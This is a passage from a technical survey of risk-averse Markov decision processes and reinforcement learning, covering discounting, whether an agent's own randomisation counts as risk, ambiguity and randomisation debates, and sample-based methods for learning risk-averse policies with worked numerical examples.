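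The settled policy may be the wrong one for good long-run performance. In the example, a discount factor of 0.99 delays the switch until step 56. As the discount factor approaches 1, the switch moves off to infinity, and an agent that cares about the undiscounted long-run average with beta = 1 stays careful for ever. Pitera and Stettner explain that the policy settles because the effective beta goes to 0 while the discount factor is fixed, whereas the long-run average problem holds beta fixed and lets the discount factor approach 1. They report that, if every state can reach every other in one step, then for any given step the agent's rule at that step is optimal for the long-run average once the discount factor is close enough to 1.

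Keeping beta constant at every step of the recursion avoids the drift. *A Note on a New Class of Recursive Utilities*, by Asienkiewicz and Jaśkiewicz, shows that this nested version has an optimal policy that does not change over time. But the agent then no longer minimises the entropic risk of its discounted total.

### Total rewards without discounting

The drift also disappears if the agent doesn't discount at all. Su, Grand-Clément and Petrik (2024), in *Risk-averse Total-reward MDPs with ERM and EVaR*, consider processes that are sure to end eventually under every fixed policy. They show that a fixed policy is optimal for the entropic measure whenever the optimal risk is finite, and that the same holds for entropic value at risk. For the latter, the agent solves the entropic problem for each beta and keeps the best result. This again combines two minimisations, so the order is harmless.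 They classify objectives by what an optimal policy has to take into account:

| Risk measure | Discounted total | Undiscounted total |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value | Current state | Current state |
| Nested CVaR | Current state | Current state |
| Entropic, static | State and time | Current state |
| Entropic value at risk, static | State and time | Current state |
| Value at risk or CVaR, static | History | History |

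For static CVaR, the accumulated payoff is all of the history that the agent needs.

Leaving out the discount factor also changes what the problem means, because a risk-averse agent values discounting and random stopping differently. Textbooks often justify discounting as a chance that the process stops. This holds under risk neutrality, where a reward of 1 per step is worth 20 whether the agent discounts at 0.95 or the process continues after each step with probability 0.95. Under risk aversion, the discounted total is still worth 20 for every beta because it is certain. The total with random stopping varies from run to run, and an entropic agent with beta = 0.1 values it at only 11.3. If each step costs 1 instead, the discounted risk is 20, but the risk under random stopping is infinite from beta ≈ 0.051 onwards. Su and colleagues therefore advise against using a discount factor to represent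 random stopping when the agent is risk-averse.

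## Which randomness the agent is averse to

An agent that follows the risk-averse Bellman equation can choose one best action in each state, so it never needs to randomise. Agents still randomise in practice, for example to try out actions they know little about or to be unpredictable to an opponent. The risk measure could then cover the randomness of the agent's own actions as well as the randomness of the world. By the usual convention, the agent is averse to randomness from its environment and from other agents but not to its own. *Tractable Equilibrium Computation in Markov Games through Risk Aversion* states this convention explicitly, while researchers in risk-sensitive control and reinforcement learning mostly take it for granted.

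### An average outside the risk measure

Suppose a policy picks action a in state s with probability pi(a | s). The usual way to extend the risk-averse Bellman equation to such a policy is

V(s) = sum over a of pi(a | s) × { r(s, a) − gamma × rho_{s,a}(V) }.

Here rho_{s,a} covers only the transition to the next state, after the agent has picked a. The agent then averages over its own actions, so it is risk-neutral about which action it draws. With rho = −E, the position of the average makes no difference, because an average of averages is the overall average. With other measures, it can matter a lot.

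Çavuş and Ruszczyński also consider the alternative of putting the agent's draw inside the risk measure. In payoff terms,

V(s) = −rho( r(s, A) + gamma V(S') ),

where A is the action the agent draws and S' is the next state.

*Distributional Method for Risk Averse Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Jaimungal and Martin, 2023) uses this version with nested coherent measures on a finite MDP. The Bellman equation still has exactly one solution, and a policy that depends only on the current state is optimal. But the value of a randomised policy is no longer the average of the values of its actions, so an agent that learns by trial would have to estimate a value for every possible mixture of actions in every state, instead of one value per action. The paper avoids this by estimating, for each action and each threshold q, the expected amount by which the cost exceeds q. For a mixture, this amount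 is the average of the amounts for its actions, and the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula converts it into the mixture's CVaR.

### Three ways to measure the risk of a randomised policy

The difference appears even in a problem without states. Let W be the randomness the agent does not control, R(a, W) the payoff of action a, and pi(a) the probability that the agent draws a.

- The action-by-action risk is the average, over the agent's own actions, of the risk of each: sum over a of pi(a) rho(R(a, W)).
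- The aggregate risk is the risk of the payoff after averaging it over the agent's own actions: rho(sum over a of pi(a) R(a, W)).
- The joint risk is the risk of the payoff with the agent's own draw included: rho(R(A, W)).

The action-by-action and aggregate versions both respect the convention, and *Tractable Equilibrium Computation in Markov Games through Risk Aversion* uses both.

An agent using the entropic measure with beta = 1 tosses a fair coin to choose between a sure payoff of 1 and a sure payoff of 0. The action-by-action risk is 0.5 × (−1) + 0.5 × 0 = −0.5. The aggregate risk is also −0.5, because the average payoff is a sure 0.5. The joint risk is log(0.5 e^(−1) + 0.5) ≈ −0.380.

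Now suppose that somebody else tosses a fair coin and the agent wins 1 if it guesses the result. If it guesses heads, it wins with probability 0.5, and all three versions give −0.380. If it tosses its own coin to choose a guess, the action-by-action risk stays at −0.380 because each guess has that risk, and the joint risk stays at −0.380 because the agent still wins with probability 0.5. But the aggregate risk falls to −0.5, because the payoff averaged over the two guesses is 0.5 whichever way the other person's coin lands.

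| Risk (entropic, beta = 1) | Own coin picks a sure 1 or a sure 0 | Own coin picks the guess |
|---|---|---|
| Action by action | −0.5 | −0.380 |
| Aggregate | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Joint | −0.380 | −0.380 |

The action-by-action and aggregate risks are both nested evaluations by an agent that is risk-neutral about its own toss, but they assume different orders of events. If the agent tosses first, it faces the risk rho(R(a, W)) once it has drawn a, and averaging these risks over a gives the action-by-action risk. If W comes first, the agent averages the payoff over its toss for each outcome of W and then applies rho, which gives the aggregate risk. An entropic agent that is averse to both sources of randomness gets the joint risk in either order, by the tower property.

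In the dual representation, the order determines whether the adversary sees the agent's action before changing the probabilities of W:

- action by action: sum over a of pi(a) × sup over Q of { E_Q[−R(a, W)] − D(Q) };
- aggregate: sup over Q of { sum over a of pi(a) E_Q[−R(a, W)] − D(Q) }.

An adversary who sees the agent guess heads lowers the probability of heads from 0.5 to 0.269 and incurs a penalty of 0.111. An adversary who knows only that the agent guesses at random gains nothing by changing the coin, so it leaves the coin fair. In robust MDPs, these two adversaries correspond to (s, a)-rectangular and s-rectangular sets, respectively. Under the joint risk, the adversary can also change the agent's own coin. In the example with the sure payoffs, it lowers the probability of the payoff of 1 to 0.269.

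An adversary who can choose a different Q for each action does at least as well as one who must use a single Q for all of them, so for any given policy the aggregate risk is never above the action-by-action risk. *Tractable Equilibrium Computation in Markov Games through Risk Aversion* nevertheless describes the aggregate version as leading to more conservative solutions.

The aggregate risk also depends on the joint distribution of the results of different actions, which an MDP does not specify. Suppose that each of two actions wins 1 with probability 0.5, and the agent mixes them equally. If one action wins exactly when the other loses, as in the guessing game, the aggregate risk is −0.5. If the two results are independent, it is −0.438, and if they are always equal, it is −0.380. The transition probabilities are the same in all three cases. This problem does not arise in a game, because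 the opponents' moves are the same whichever action the agent draws.

### When randomising lowers the risk

When risk is evaluated separately for each action, randomising cannot lower it below that of the least risky action, because the risk of a mixture is an average of the individual actions' risks.

Randomising can help under the aggregate risk. Let a be the best single action and Q the adversary's best response to it. By the derivative formula for rho, moving a little probability from a to another action b lowers the risk whenever b has the higher expected payoff under Q. Suppose the coin in the guessing game lands heads with probability 0.6. Always guessing heads has a risk of −0.477, and the adversary's response lowers the probability of heads to 0.356, which makes tails the better guess. The agent does best by guessing heads with probability 0.703, for an aggregate risk of −0.520.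 The adversary's response to that mixture makes the coin fair. Randomising no longer helps once the probability of heads reaches 0.731, because the adversary's response to always guessing heads then leaves heads at least as likely as tails.

Whether randomising can reduce the joint risk depends on the risk measure. *"Dice"-sion making under uncertainty* (Delage, Kuhn and Wiesemann, 2019) calls a law-invariant measure mixture-quasiconcave if tossing a coin, fair or biased, between two payoffs is always at least as risky as the less risky payoff. It proves that an agent with such a measure never gains by randomising, whatever its options are.

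CVaR has this property, and Çavuş and Ruszczyński prove that deterministic rules suffice for it. For a fixed z, the expression in the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula for a mixture is the average of its values for the individual actions. Using one z for the whole mixture is no better than choosing the best z for each action, so the CVaR of the mixture is at least the average of the CVaRs. Delage and colleagues use the same argument for every optimised certainty equivalent, including the entropic measure. Shortfall measures need a different argument. If E[l(−X − m)] ≤ r holds for a coin toss between two payoffs, it holds for at least one of them, so the less risky payoff needs no more cash than the toss. Spectral measures, value at risk and the mean-variance measure are also mixture-quasiconcave.

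Mean-semideviation is the main exception among the common families. Delage and colleagues show that, for every order and every positive kappa, there are two payoffs such that tossing a coin to choose between them is less risky than taking either one.

*Risk-Averse Markov Decision Processes through a Distributional Lens* (2022) gives an example of this under a coherent measure. Option A loses 5 with probability 0.1, option B loses 1.4 with probability 0.5, and otherwise the loss is zero. The agent's risk is the larger of two numbers. The first is CVaR at level 0.5, and the second is 0.8 times the expected loss plus 0.2 times CVaR at level 0.1.

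| | CVaR at level 0.5 | Weighted average | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | 1.0 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Option B | 1.4 | 0.84 | 1.4 |
| Fair coin between A and B | 1.2 | 1.12 | 1.2 |

Each column is a spectral measure, and the coin doesn't beat the better option in either column. But A does badly in one column and B in the other, so the coin has the lowest maximum across the two. By Kusuoka's theorem, every law-invariant coherent measure is a worst case over spectral measures, so randomising can help only when that worst case includes more than one spectral measure.

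Even then, randomizing can help only when the agent cannot blend its options, as when a patient decides whether to have a transplant. Delage and colleagues prove that, under any law-invariant convex measure, holding half of each of two payoffs is never riskier than tossing a fair coin between them. An investor who can split money between two shares therefore gains nothing from tossing a coin.

### A transplant by lottery

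Çavuş and Ruszczyński work through such a case, with probabilities chosen for illustration only. A patient who needs an organ can wait or have a transplant. Waiting gives one more month of life, after which the patient dies with probability 0.00118 and otherwise faces the same choice. The transplant kills the patient with probability 0.09218 and otherwise gives a life expectancy of about 610 months.

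A risk-neutral patient waits, because waiting forever has an expectation of 1/0.00118 ≈ 847 months, compared with 0.908 × 610 ≈ 554 months for the transplant.

The risk-averse patient uses nested mean-semideviation of order 1 with kappa = 1, which lowers the value of life after a transplant to 515.35 months. Under this measure, a payoff of L with probability g, and otherwise nothing, has a certainty equivalent of g²L. The transplant is therefore worth 0.90782² × 515.35 ≈ 424.7 months. The value of waiting forever satisfies v = 1 + 0.99882² v, so v is about 424.0 months. If the patient has to choose between the two, the transplant is better by less than a month.

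If the patient may also randomise, with the lottery inside the risk measure, the best policy is to wait with probability 0.9873 and have the transplant with probability 0.0127 each month. Solving the Bellman equation for this policy gives a value of about 427.6 months, almost 3 months more than an immediate transplant. A patient who survives waits about six and a half years on average before the operation.

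Çavuş and Ruszczyński explain that the lottery dilutes the risk of dying in the operation over a long waiting time. In the dual representation, an adversary can nearly double the probability of the outcomes below the mean, here the deaths, but must scale down the probabilities of all better outcomes in equal proportion. If the patient has the transplant for certain, the adversary takes all the probability it moves from successful transplants, which are worth 515 months. With the lottery, it takes almost all of it from surviving another month of waiting, which is worth only about 429 months.

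### Seeing the coin before acting

The lottery works only if the patient follows its result. Suppose the draw selects "transplant". The operation is now worth 424.7 months, but waiting one more month and then returning to the lottery is worth 427.6, so the patient waits. The same reasoning applies each time the draw selects "transplant". A patient who always expects to follow the next draw therefore never has the operation and gets the 424.0 months from waiting forever, which is less than the patient would have had without the lottery.

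Delage and colleagues describe the same problem for a manager who must choose one of several projects, each with two equally likely payoffs. In millions of dollars, project 1 pays 0.59 or 0.45, project 2 pays 1.79 or 0.04, and project 4 pays 5.39 or −0.10. The manager measures risk by the average squared shortfall below the mean, minus the mean (a measure that is convex but not monotone). Project 2 is the best single choice, with a risk of −0.53. Picking project 1 with probability 0.81 and project 4 with probability 0.19 lowers the risk to −0.69. After the draw, however, the risk is −0.52 for project 1 and 1.13 for project 4, so the manager would prefer project 2 in either case.

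They suggest that the manager could have a third party make the draw, sign a contract with a penalty for deviating, or announce the plan publicly. They also accept that some people will reject any risk measure that rewards randomising, but point out that such measures are routinely used.

The aggregate risk leads to the same difficulty. In the guessing game with a 60% chance of heads, the agent randomizes and guesses tails 30% of the time. Once its randomization has selected tails, guessing tails has a risk of −0.291 and guessing heads has a risk of −0.477, so the agent will want to guess heads instead. This never happens when the risk is computed separately for each action, because an agent willing to mix two actions must then consider them equally good.

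### Can a coin remove ambiguity?

Randomising looks more attractive when the agent doesn't know the probabilities. Delage and colleagues consider an urn with balls of K colours in unknown proportions. The agent names a colour, loses 1 if the next ball has that colour, and otherwise wins 1. If it names a fixed colour, the worst case is that every ball has that colour, so the risk is 1. If it names a colour uniformly at random, it loses with probability 1/K whatever the urn contains. With ten colours and CVaR at level 0.2, randomising reduces the risk from 1 to 0.

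They prove that this holds for any monotone, cash-invariant measure that evaluates payoffs under the worst distribution in a set and satisfies a mild continuity condition. If the set is large enough, there is an urn of this kind for which a random choice beats every deterministic choice. So the worst-case version of CVaR does reward randomising, although CVaR never does when the agent knows the probabilities.

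*The value of randomized strategies in distributionally robust risk averse network interdiction games* (2020) compares randomised and deterministic plans for blocking links in a network to hinder an opponent. It computes the plans from 20 scenarios. In every instance where a randomised plan improved the worst-case CVaR by at least 1% on those scenarios, it also had a lower CVaR than the best deterministic plan on new scenarios.

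All these gains assume that the adversary cannot react to the agent's draw. If it could refill the urn after learning which colour the agent had bet on, the agent would lose for certain, whether or not it had randomised. Whether randomising helps therefore depends on the agent's view of the timing, and economists have argued about this since 1961, when Howard Raiffa used a coin to criticise Ellsberg's choices. Someone who tosses a fair coin to choose between betting on red and black in the unknown urn wins with probability one half whatever the colour of the ball, as with the known urn. Raiffa therefore saw no reason to pay more for a bet on the known urn.

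Saito (2011), in *Preference for Randomization and Ambiguity Aversion*, replied that the timing of the toss is crucial. Saito (2014), in *Preferences for Flexibility and Randomization under Uncertainty*, lists three problems with Raiffa's argument:

- It evaluates the toss separately for each colour of the ball. One can just as naturally evaluate it for each side of the coin, and then the agent holds an ambiguous bet whichever side comes up.
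- In Ellsberg's questions the experimenter fixes the colour before asking about the urns, so the agent has nothing to toss a coin about.
- The agent must be able to commit to the result of the toss.

In Saito's model, the value of a randomised choice is delta times its aggregate value plus (1 − delta) times its action-by-action value. Delta, between 0 and 1, is the agent's belief that its own randomising removes the effects of uncertainty. Raiffa's argument assumes that delta is 1. The basic model uses maxmin preferences, and an appendix extends it to variational preferences, which include the entropic case. In the guessing game with a fair coin, a random guess is then worth 0.380 + 0.120 × delta.

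Delta also affects observable behaviour, even if the agent tosses the coin only in its head. An agent with a delta of 0 is indifferent between choosing its guess and having to bet on heads. An agent with a higher delta would pay up to 0.120 × delta to be allowed to choose.

Later papers disagree about what happens when the agent randomises before nature moves. Monet and Vergopoulos (2023) object that reasoning colour by colour makes sense only if the ambiguous event happens before the toss, an assumption they find too restrictive. *Randomization and Ambiguity Aversion* (Ke and Zhang, 2020) models an agent who believes that nature has chosen a set of possible distributions before the agent moves, but has not yet chosen which of them applies. Randomising can then protect the agent against nature's choice of set.

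Akita and Nakamura (2025) argue in *Randomization and ambiguity perception* that tossing first can do harm. Their example is a person who knows little about the weather in Athens or Beijing and tosses a coin to decide which city's temperature to bet on. The person ends up with an ambiguous bet whichever side comes up, so the coin provides no hedge, and the payoff now depends on two unfamiliar cities instead of one. In their model, the agent can narrow its set of plausible distributions through mental effort, and chooses how far to narrow it before the toss. The agent would like to study Athens for one bet and Beijing for the other, but must choose a single effort for both. A toss can therefore be worth less than the average of the two bets, but never more. Such an agent is more averse to its own coin than the action-by-action rule allows.

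Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang (2024), in *Randomization advice and ambiguity aversion*, tested Raiffa's hedge in a laboratory. Subjects could bet on white, which won with probability 49%, or on green or yellow, whose proportions in a second urn they did not know. Some subjects could also choose a coin bet, for which the experimenter drew the balls, then tossed a fair coin to decide whether to bet on green or yellow. The coin bet wins with probability 50% whatever the second urn contains, and having the experimenter carry it out removes both the timing and commitment problems. Of the 54 subjects who had this option and no further explanation, 37% still bet on white and only 26% chose the coin.

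Other groups first watched two short videos, one explaining the hedge for each colour of ball and the other for each side of the coin. Of those who had the coin option, 23% then bet on white and 55% chose the coin. Of those without it, who could only imagine a coin, 58% bet on white. This difference is large, although Kuzmics and colleagues decided to test it only after seeing the data. It suggests that many people value a random choice when somebody else carries it out, but don't trust themselves to do it alone. Someone who tosses a coin in private can always toss again if they dislike the ambiguous bet it gives them.

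### Arguments for and against the convention

The convention is easiest to justify when the risk measure expresses distrust of the probabilities. An agent may doubt its model of the environment, but not a random number generator that it runs itself. Under the joint risk, the agent would prepare for an adversary who tampers with that generator. The convention also keeps the computation simple, since the value of a mixture is an average of the values of its actions. In games, it ensures that equilibria exist.

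Of the two versions that follow the convention, the action-by-action risk suits an MDP, where the next state comes after the action and may depend on it. The aggregate risk suits a game in which the opponents choose without seeing the agent's move, if the agent can commit to the action it draws.

The convention is much harder to defend for an agent that trusts its probabilities and dislikes a spread of outcomes. Suppose an agent has to collect data on two actions, one that pays 100 and one that loses 100, and chooses between them with a fair coin. Its action-by-action risk is 0 for any beta, the same as for a sure payoff of 0, whereas its joint entropic risk with beta = 1 is 99.3. The aggregate risk is open to a similar objection in the guessing game. When both coins are known to be fair, guessing at random lowers the agent's aggregate risk from −0.380 to −0.5, even though it still wins 1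 or 0 with equal probability, as it does with a fixed guess.

Leaving the randomness of action choices out of the risk matters little for an agent that plans on its own and measures risk action by action, because some deterministic policy is always optimal. It matters for policies that randomise for another reason, such as exploration, and for the people affected by the outcomes. If a hospital assigns treatments at random, a patient's outcome varies with the assignment just as it varies with the disease. A hospital that reports only the action-by-action risk of its policy leaves out the risk from random assignment.

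## Learning risk-averse policies from samples

A learning agent has only the rewards and states it observes while acting or gets from a simulator. This is enough for a risk-neutral agent, because the sample mean is an unbiased estimate of the expected value at any sample size. Most risk measures have no equally simple estimate.

### Why tails need more samples

With z = 0, the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula for CVaR at level 0.2 assigns each draw of the gamble the value 20/0.2 = 100 if the gamble loses 20 and 0 otherwise. These values average 10, the correct CVaR, but their standard deviation is 30, compared with 9 for the payoffs. An agent therefore needs 900 draws to reduce the standard error to 1, whereas estimating the mean equally precisely takes 81. In general, if payoffs range over an interval of length B, the standard error of the CVaR estimate at level lambda after n draws is at most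 about B/√(lambda n), so the required number of draws grows like 1/lambda.

A nested measure is also hard to estimate, because the agent needs the risk of the next step in every state but may have seen only one transition from a given state. The CVaR of a single draw is the loss in that draw, so on average it equals the expected loss. The gamble's true CVaR at level 0.2 is 10, but the estimate averages −3 from one draw, 1.3 from two, 7.88 from five and 9.97 from fifty. The estimates are too low on average because the formula picks the z that gives the lowest value on the sample.

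The value of each next state is itself a risk that the agent has to estimate, so the estimates are nested. A tree with 50 draws at each of 10 steps has about 10^17 branches.

### Policy gradients from the worst-case distribution

Policy gradient methods describe a policy by adjustable numbers, usually the weights of a neural network, and change them in the direction that lowers the estimated risk. For CVaR and a single weight theta, the derivative is

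(1/lambda) E[ (−X − z)^+ × d log pi(A)/d theta ],

where z is the value at risk, A is the action the agent draws, and the last factor is the proportional change in the probability of A as theta rises.

Suppose the agent plays the gamble with probability theta = 0.5 and otherwise takes the sure 2. Its CVaR at level 0.2 is 5, and its value at risk is 0. A draw contributes to the derivative only if the agent plays the gamble and loses 20, which happens one time in twenty. Such a draw contributes 20/0.2 × 2 = 200, so the derivative is 200/20 = 10, and the agent should play the gamble less often. A batch of twenty draws has a 36% chance of containing no such loss, in which case the agent learns nothing from it.

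In 2015 Tamar and three colleagues derived gradients of this kind for coherent measures in general. The adversary's distribution Q replaces P in the expectation, and the agent doesn't need to differentiate Q, for the same reason as in the derivative formula for the dual representation. Tamar and colleagues used policies that could not change with time and tested them on simple financial problems. *Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Convex Risk Measures* (Coache and Jaimungal, 2022) extended the method to nested convex measures and to policies that change over time.

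The extension needs an extra term because the penalty depends on how far the adversary departs from the distribution that the policy produces, so changing the policy changes the penalty. For an entropic agent with beta = 0.1 who plays the gamble half the time, the derivative of the risk with respect to theta is 4.7. Leaving out the extra term would give 18.0.

Their algorithm trains two neural networks. The actor chooses actions, and the critic predicts the remaining risk from each state and time. The algorithm repeats four steps:

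1. The agent runs a batch of episodes under the current policy.
2. A simulator draws 1,000 transitions from each visited state. The agent uses them to estimate the one-step risk of the reward combined with the critic's prediction for the next state, and adjusts the critic towards this estimate by least squares.
3. The agent freezes the critic, draws new transitions and finds the adversary's worst-case weights for each state.
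4. It computes the gradient from these weights and changes the policy slightly.

The critic replaces the tree, so the algorithm needs only one layer of inner draws. It still needs a simulator that can restart from any state, and a run can take up to 24 hours.

In the first of three tests, an agent trades an asset over five periods, and the asset's price tends to return to a fixed level. The risk-neutral agent buys below that level and sells above it. Agents with nested CVaR at level 0.2 wait for larger deviations, and their final wealth varies less, with fewer large losses. In the second test, an agent sells a call option and hedges it with ten trades over a month, paying a fee per share and without observing the volatility. The spread of its final wealth shrinks as lambda falls. In the third, a rover crosses a plane beside a cliff, with a penalty of 100 for falling, and it stays further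 from the edge the more risk-averse it is.

In all three tests the adversary reweights the agent's action and the next state together, so the agent's own randomisation counts as risk. This suits the rover, because the noise in its actions represents slippery ground, but in the trading test the noise is only the agent's exploration.

Including the randomness of the agent's own action choice in the risk can also lead a gradient method to the worse action. Suppose the alternative to the gamble is a sure loss of 11. At level 0.2 the gamble is better, with a CVaR of 10. But if the agent plays it with probability theta, the joint risk is 11 + 4.5 theta until theta reaches 8/9, where it peaks at 15, and then falls to 10. An agent that starts by mixing the two equally will follow the gradient to the sure loss. If it measured each action's risk separately and averaged them by probability, the risk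 would be 11 − theta, and the gradient would lead to the gamble. Coache and Jaimungal cite a 2021 result by Huang and colleagues that gradient methods for dynamic risk measures may miss the best policy, and they leave open whether their own algorithm converges.

### Training the critic with a score

The critic does not need the inner draws if it learns by minimising a score. CVaR and value at risk are jointly elicitable, so a network can learn to predict both from the state by minimising their average joint score over all observed transitions. Conditional elicitability means that the minimiser is the correct pair in each state. One transition per state is enough because the network pools information from similar states. Coache and colleagues introduced this approach to reinforcement learning in 2023.

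Zhang and Godin (2026) applied it to a much larger problem in *Insights on Time-consistent Deep Hedging under Elicitable Dynamic Risk Measures*. Their agent sells a one-year option on a basket of four bank shares, worth about 12 dollars, and can trade the shares on each of 252 days at a cost of 0.1%. The price model is estimated from ten years of daily returns. One network predicts the value at risk, and a second predicts how far CVaR exceeds it.

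The logarithmic score, log c + (1/c){...}, becomes flat when the CVaR forecast c is large, and nested risk builds up as the calculation moves back through the year. Zhang and Godin therefore split the year into blocks, train the last block first, and shift the forecasts in each block by a constant to keep the score steeply curved. By cash invariance, the shift doesn't change which actions are best. Without the shift, training was unstable or diverged. Because tail samples are scarce, they also scale the number of simulated paths per policy update by 1/lambda.

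The resulting policies were compared with a static one, trained to minimise the CVaR of the total over the whole year. The table shows the average loss in the worst 5% of 10,000 test paths, for agents trained at level 0.05 on the one-year option and tested on options with less time to run.

| Months to expiry | 12 | 10 | 8 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static policy | 4.16 | 4.16 | 4.22 | 4.35 | 4.60 | 4.63 |
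| Nested policy, logarithmic score | 4.89 | 4.34 | 3.94 | 3.64 | 3.58 | 3.58 |

The static policy performs better on the problem it was trained for, and the nested policy performs better at horizons of eight months or less. Over the full year, the nested policy has a smaller standard deviation (1.71 against 2.64), but it loses 1.11 on average, while the static policy gains 0.22. The static result could probably be improved, because the best static policy depends on the gains and losses so far, and the state that Zhang and Godin describe leaves out the cash account.

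For an option worth 12 dollars, the critic with the logarithmic score estimated the nested CVaR at 137 dollars, more than eight times the static CVaR of the static policy. The estimate is so high because nested measures are conservative over many steps. To check the estimate, Zhang and Godin trained another critic by nested simulation on the same policy and got 150. The critic with a score that responds less to extreme losses estimated 108, while nested simulation gave 154.

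At level 0.01, the less responsive scores produced better policies than the logarithmic one, probably because a few extreme samples made training with the logarithmic score erratic. The static agent also did worse when trained at this level. It lost 9.42 on average in the worst 1% of cases, while the static agent trained at level 0.05 lost only 5.26 in its worst 1%. An agent meant to limit losses in the worst 1% of cases may thus do better if trained on the worst 5%. Zhang and Godin fixed the random seed and reported one policy for each combination of score and level, so small differences between scores could be due to chance.

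### Static objectives as ordinary learning problems

A static objective becomes an ordinary learning problem if the agent's state includes its accumulated payoff, as in the method of Bäuerle and Ott. Han and colleagues generalise this in their 2025 framework of convex scoring functions, which covers every objective of the form

rho(X) = inf over v of h( E[f(−X, v)], v ),

where f is convex in v, and h increases in its first argument. For CVaR, v is the z of the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula, and for entropic value at risk it sets the degree of risk aversion. Variance fits too, so the framework is not limited to convex risk measures.

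The agent solves an inner problem for a fixed v and then searches over v, as Bäuerle and Ott do with the target. Solving the inner problem for every v would be wasteful, so the algorithm alternates between training the actor and critic on sampled values of v and moving the samples towards the best value found so far. Han and colleagues bound the approximation error without assuming that rewards and transition probabilities change continuously with the state.

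Moghimi, Coache and Ku (2026) use distributional reinforcement learning in *Decoupling Time and Risk*, so the agent estimates the whole probability distribution of its remaining payoff. The agent combines this distribution with the payoff so far and picks the action with the highest expected utility of the total. This solves the problem for every starting amount at once, and a grid search over that amount then gives the best optimised certainty equivalent. They prove that the procedure is optimal over a known, finite number of steps, for any discounting rule that never gives a later reward more weight than an earlier one.

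The discounting rule can matter as much as the risk measure. In an exactly solved example, an agent on a grid commits to one of six targets 2 to 12 moves away. With a discount factor of 0.8, a risk-neutral agent chooses a fifty-fifty chance of 70 or nothing, 4 moves away. With beta = 0.5 it chooses 40 or 10 after 6 moves, and with beta = 1.5 a sure 20 after 8 moves. Under hyperbolic discounting, which weights a reward t steps ahead by 1/(1 + t), the same three agents choose the targets 2, 10 and 12 moves away. Hyperbolic discounting is steeper than exponential discounting at first and shallower later, so the risk-neutral agent takes the nearest gamble while the risk-averse agents wait for a safer payoff.

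Lee, Pougkakiotis and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents*, avoid enlarging the state by measuring a different risk. They apply the measure to the reward of a single step, drawn at random from all the steps of the process, with earlier steps more likely because of discounting. For CVaR, the agent then faces an ordinary problem with the modified reward

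t − (1/lambda)(t − r)^+,

plus a search over the single number t. Any standard algorithm can solve the inner problem, including PPO, a widely used policy gradient method. Constraints, such as a limit on the CVaR of a safety signal, take the same form, and the algorithm learns a price for violating each one.

This measure does not depend on whether bad steps cluster in the same run. With a discount factor near 1, an agent that alternates between earning 0 and 2 has almost the same per-step risk as one that tosses a coin once and then earns either 0 forever or 2 forever, but only the first has a predictable total. The method therefore suits problems where each bad step does harm by itself, but not those where the danger is a ruinous total.

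### Q-learning one transition at a time

Q-learning keeps an estimate Q(s, a) for every state and action. After each transition, it computes the error, which is the reward plus the discounted best estimate in the next state minus Q(s, a), and adds a small fraction of this error to Q(s, a). This is a form of stochastic approximation, and the estimates settle where the errors average zero.

In 2014 Shen and three colleagues made Q-learning risk-sensitive by applying a utility function to the temporal-difference error before each update. If the agent weights negative errors four times as heavily as positive ones, its estimate for the gamble settles at −2.31, the negative of the gamble's risk under the expectile measure with k = 4. Each update needs only one transition because this risk measure, like all shortfall measures, is defined by the condition that the transformed errors average zero.

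CVaR needs an additional step. *Reinforcement Learning with Markov Risk Measures and Multipattern Risk Approximation* (Ruszczyński and Zhang, 2025) treats the choice of z as part of the agent's action. For a given z, one transition provides an unbiased sample of the quantity inside the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula, and the agent picks the action and z with the lowest average. Both methods estimate the risk of each action separately, so the agent's own exploration does not count as risk.

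Mean-semideviation and the worst case have no such formula. Ruszczyński and Zhang replace them with measures that an agent can estimate from a small batch of next states. One example is the expected value of the larger of two independently drawn losses. For the gamble, the larger loss is 20 with probability 0.19, 0 with probability 0.56 and −10 with probability 0.25, so the risk is 1.3. The same number appeared earlier as a poor estimate of CVaR, but it is the exact value of a different coherent measure, a spectral one whose weight falls linearly from 2 on the worst outcome to 0 on the best. The same construction works for any fixed batch size N and for mixtures with the mean.

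To generalise across states, they combine this with a multipattern model, in which the one-step risk in every state is a weighted average of d unknown coherent measures, and known features of the state and action give the weights. Q is then a linear function of the features, which the agent fits by regression after each episode. The agent lowers the estimated risk of actions it has rarely tried, so that it explores them. It also has to draw N next states from each state it visits, which requires a simulator, but not one that can restart from arbitrary states.

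Ruszczyński and Zhang tested the method on assigning eight workers to eight jobs that arrive one at a time, with N = 2 and equal weight on the mean and the worse draw. After 5,000 training episodes, the risk-averse policy earned 2.432 on average over 10,000 test episodes, with a standard deviation of 0.585, compared with 2.449 and 0.608 for the risk-neutral policy. Risk aversion thus lowered the mean by 0.7% and the standard deviation by about 4%. They attribute the small difference to the problem, which leaves little room to control risk.

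In a second test, an agent divides capital among five options with unknown returns. Over four stages, the risk-averse policy sometimes had the higher mean as well, probably because its caution compensated for the crude features. Over eight stages, it showed the usual trade-off, with a lower mean (12.96 against 13.01) and a lower standard deviation (2.34 against 2.41).

### How many samples an agent needs

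Regret is the total excess risk, over K episodes, of the policies an agent uses while it learns. Ruszczyński and Zhang prove that, with high probability and up to logarithmic factors, the regret of their algorithm is at most of order

d^(3/2) × H × N^(H−1) × √K

for N of at least 2, where H is the number of steps. The factor N^(H−1) comes from the dual representation. At each step, the adversary can multiply a probability by at most some constant c, and the bound grows like c^(H−1). For the average of the larger loss in each batch, c equals N. For the half-and-half mixture with N = 2 it is 1.5, for batch versions of CVaR it is at most 1/lambda, and for those of mean-semideviation at most 1 + kappa. Over eight steps, the sum 1 + c + ... + c^7, which appears in the precise bound, is 8 when c = 1, about 49 when c = 1.5 and 255 when c = 2. For CVaR at level 0.2, with c = 5, it is 97,656.

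An agent that learns only from its own episodes cannot avoid this growth under nested CVaR. Suppose that at each of H − 1 steps, the process continues with probability lambda, the CVaR level, and otherwise ends at no cost. In the last state, one of two actions costs 1 and the other costs nothing, and the agent doesn't know which. The nested adversary makes the process always continue, so choosing the wrong action adds 1 to the risk at the start. But an episode reaches the last state only with probability lambda^(H−1). With lambda = 0.2 and H = 8, this happens on average once in 78,125 episodes.

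A simulator that can restart from any state removes this obstacle, because the agent can sample the last state directly. If its estimates are off by at most d at every step, the errors add up to at most H × d, because two one-step risks differ by no more than their payoffs do. The exponential factor in nested CVaR therefore comes from exploration.

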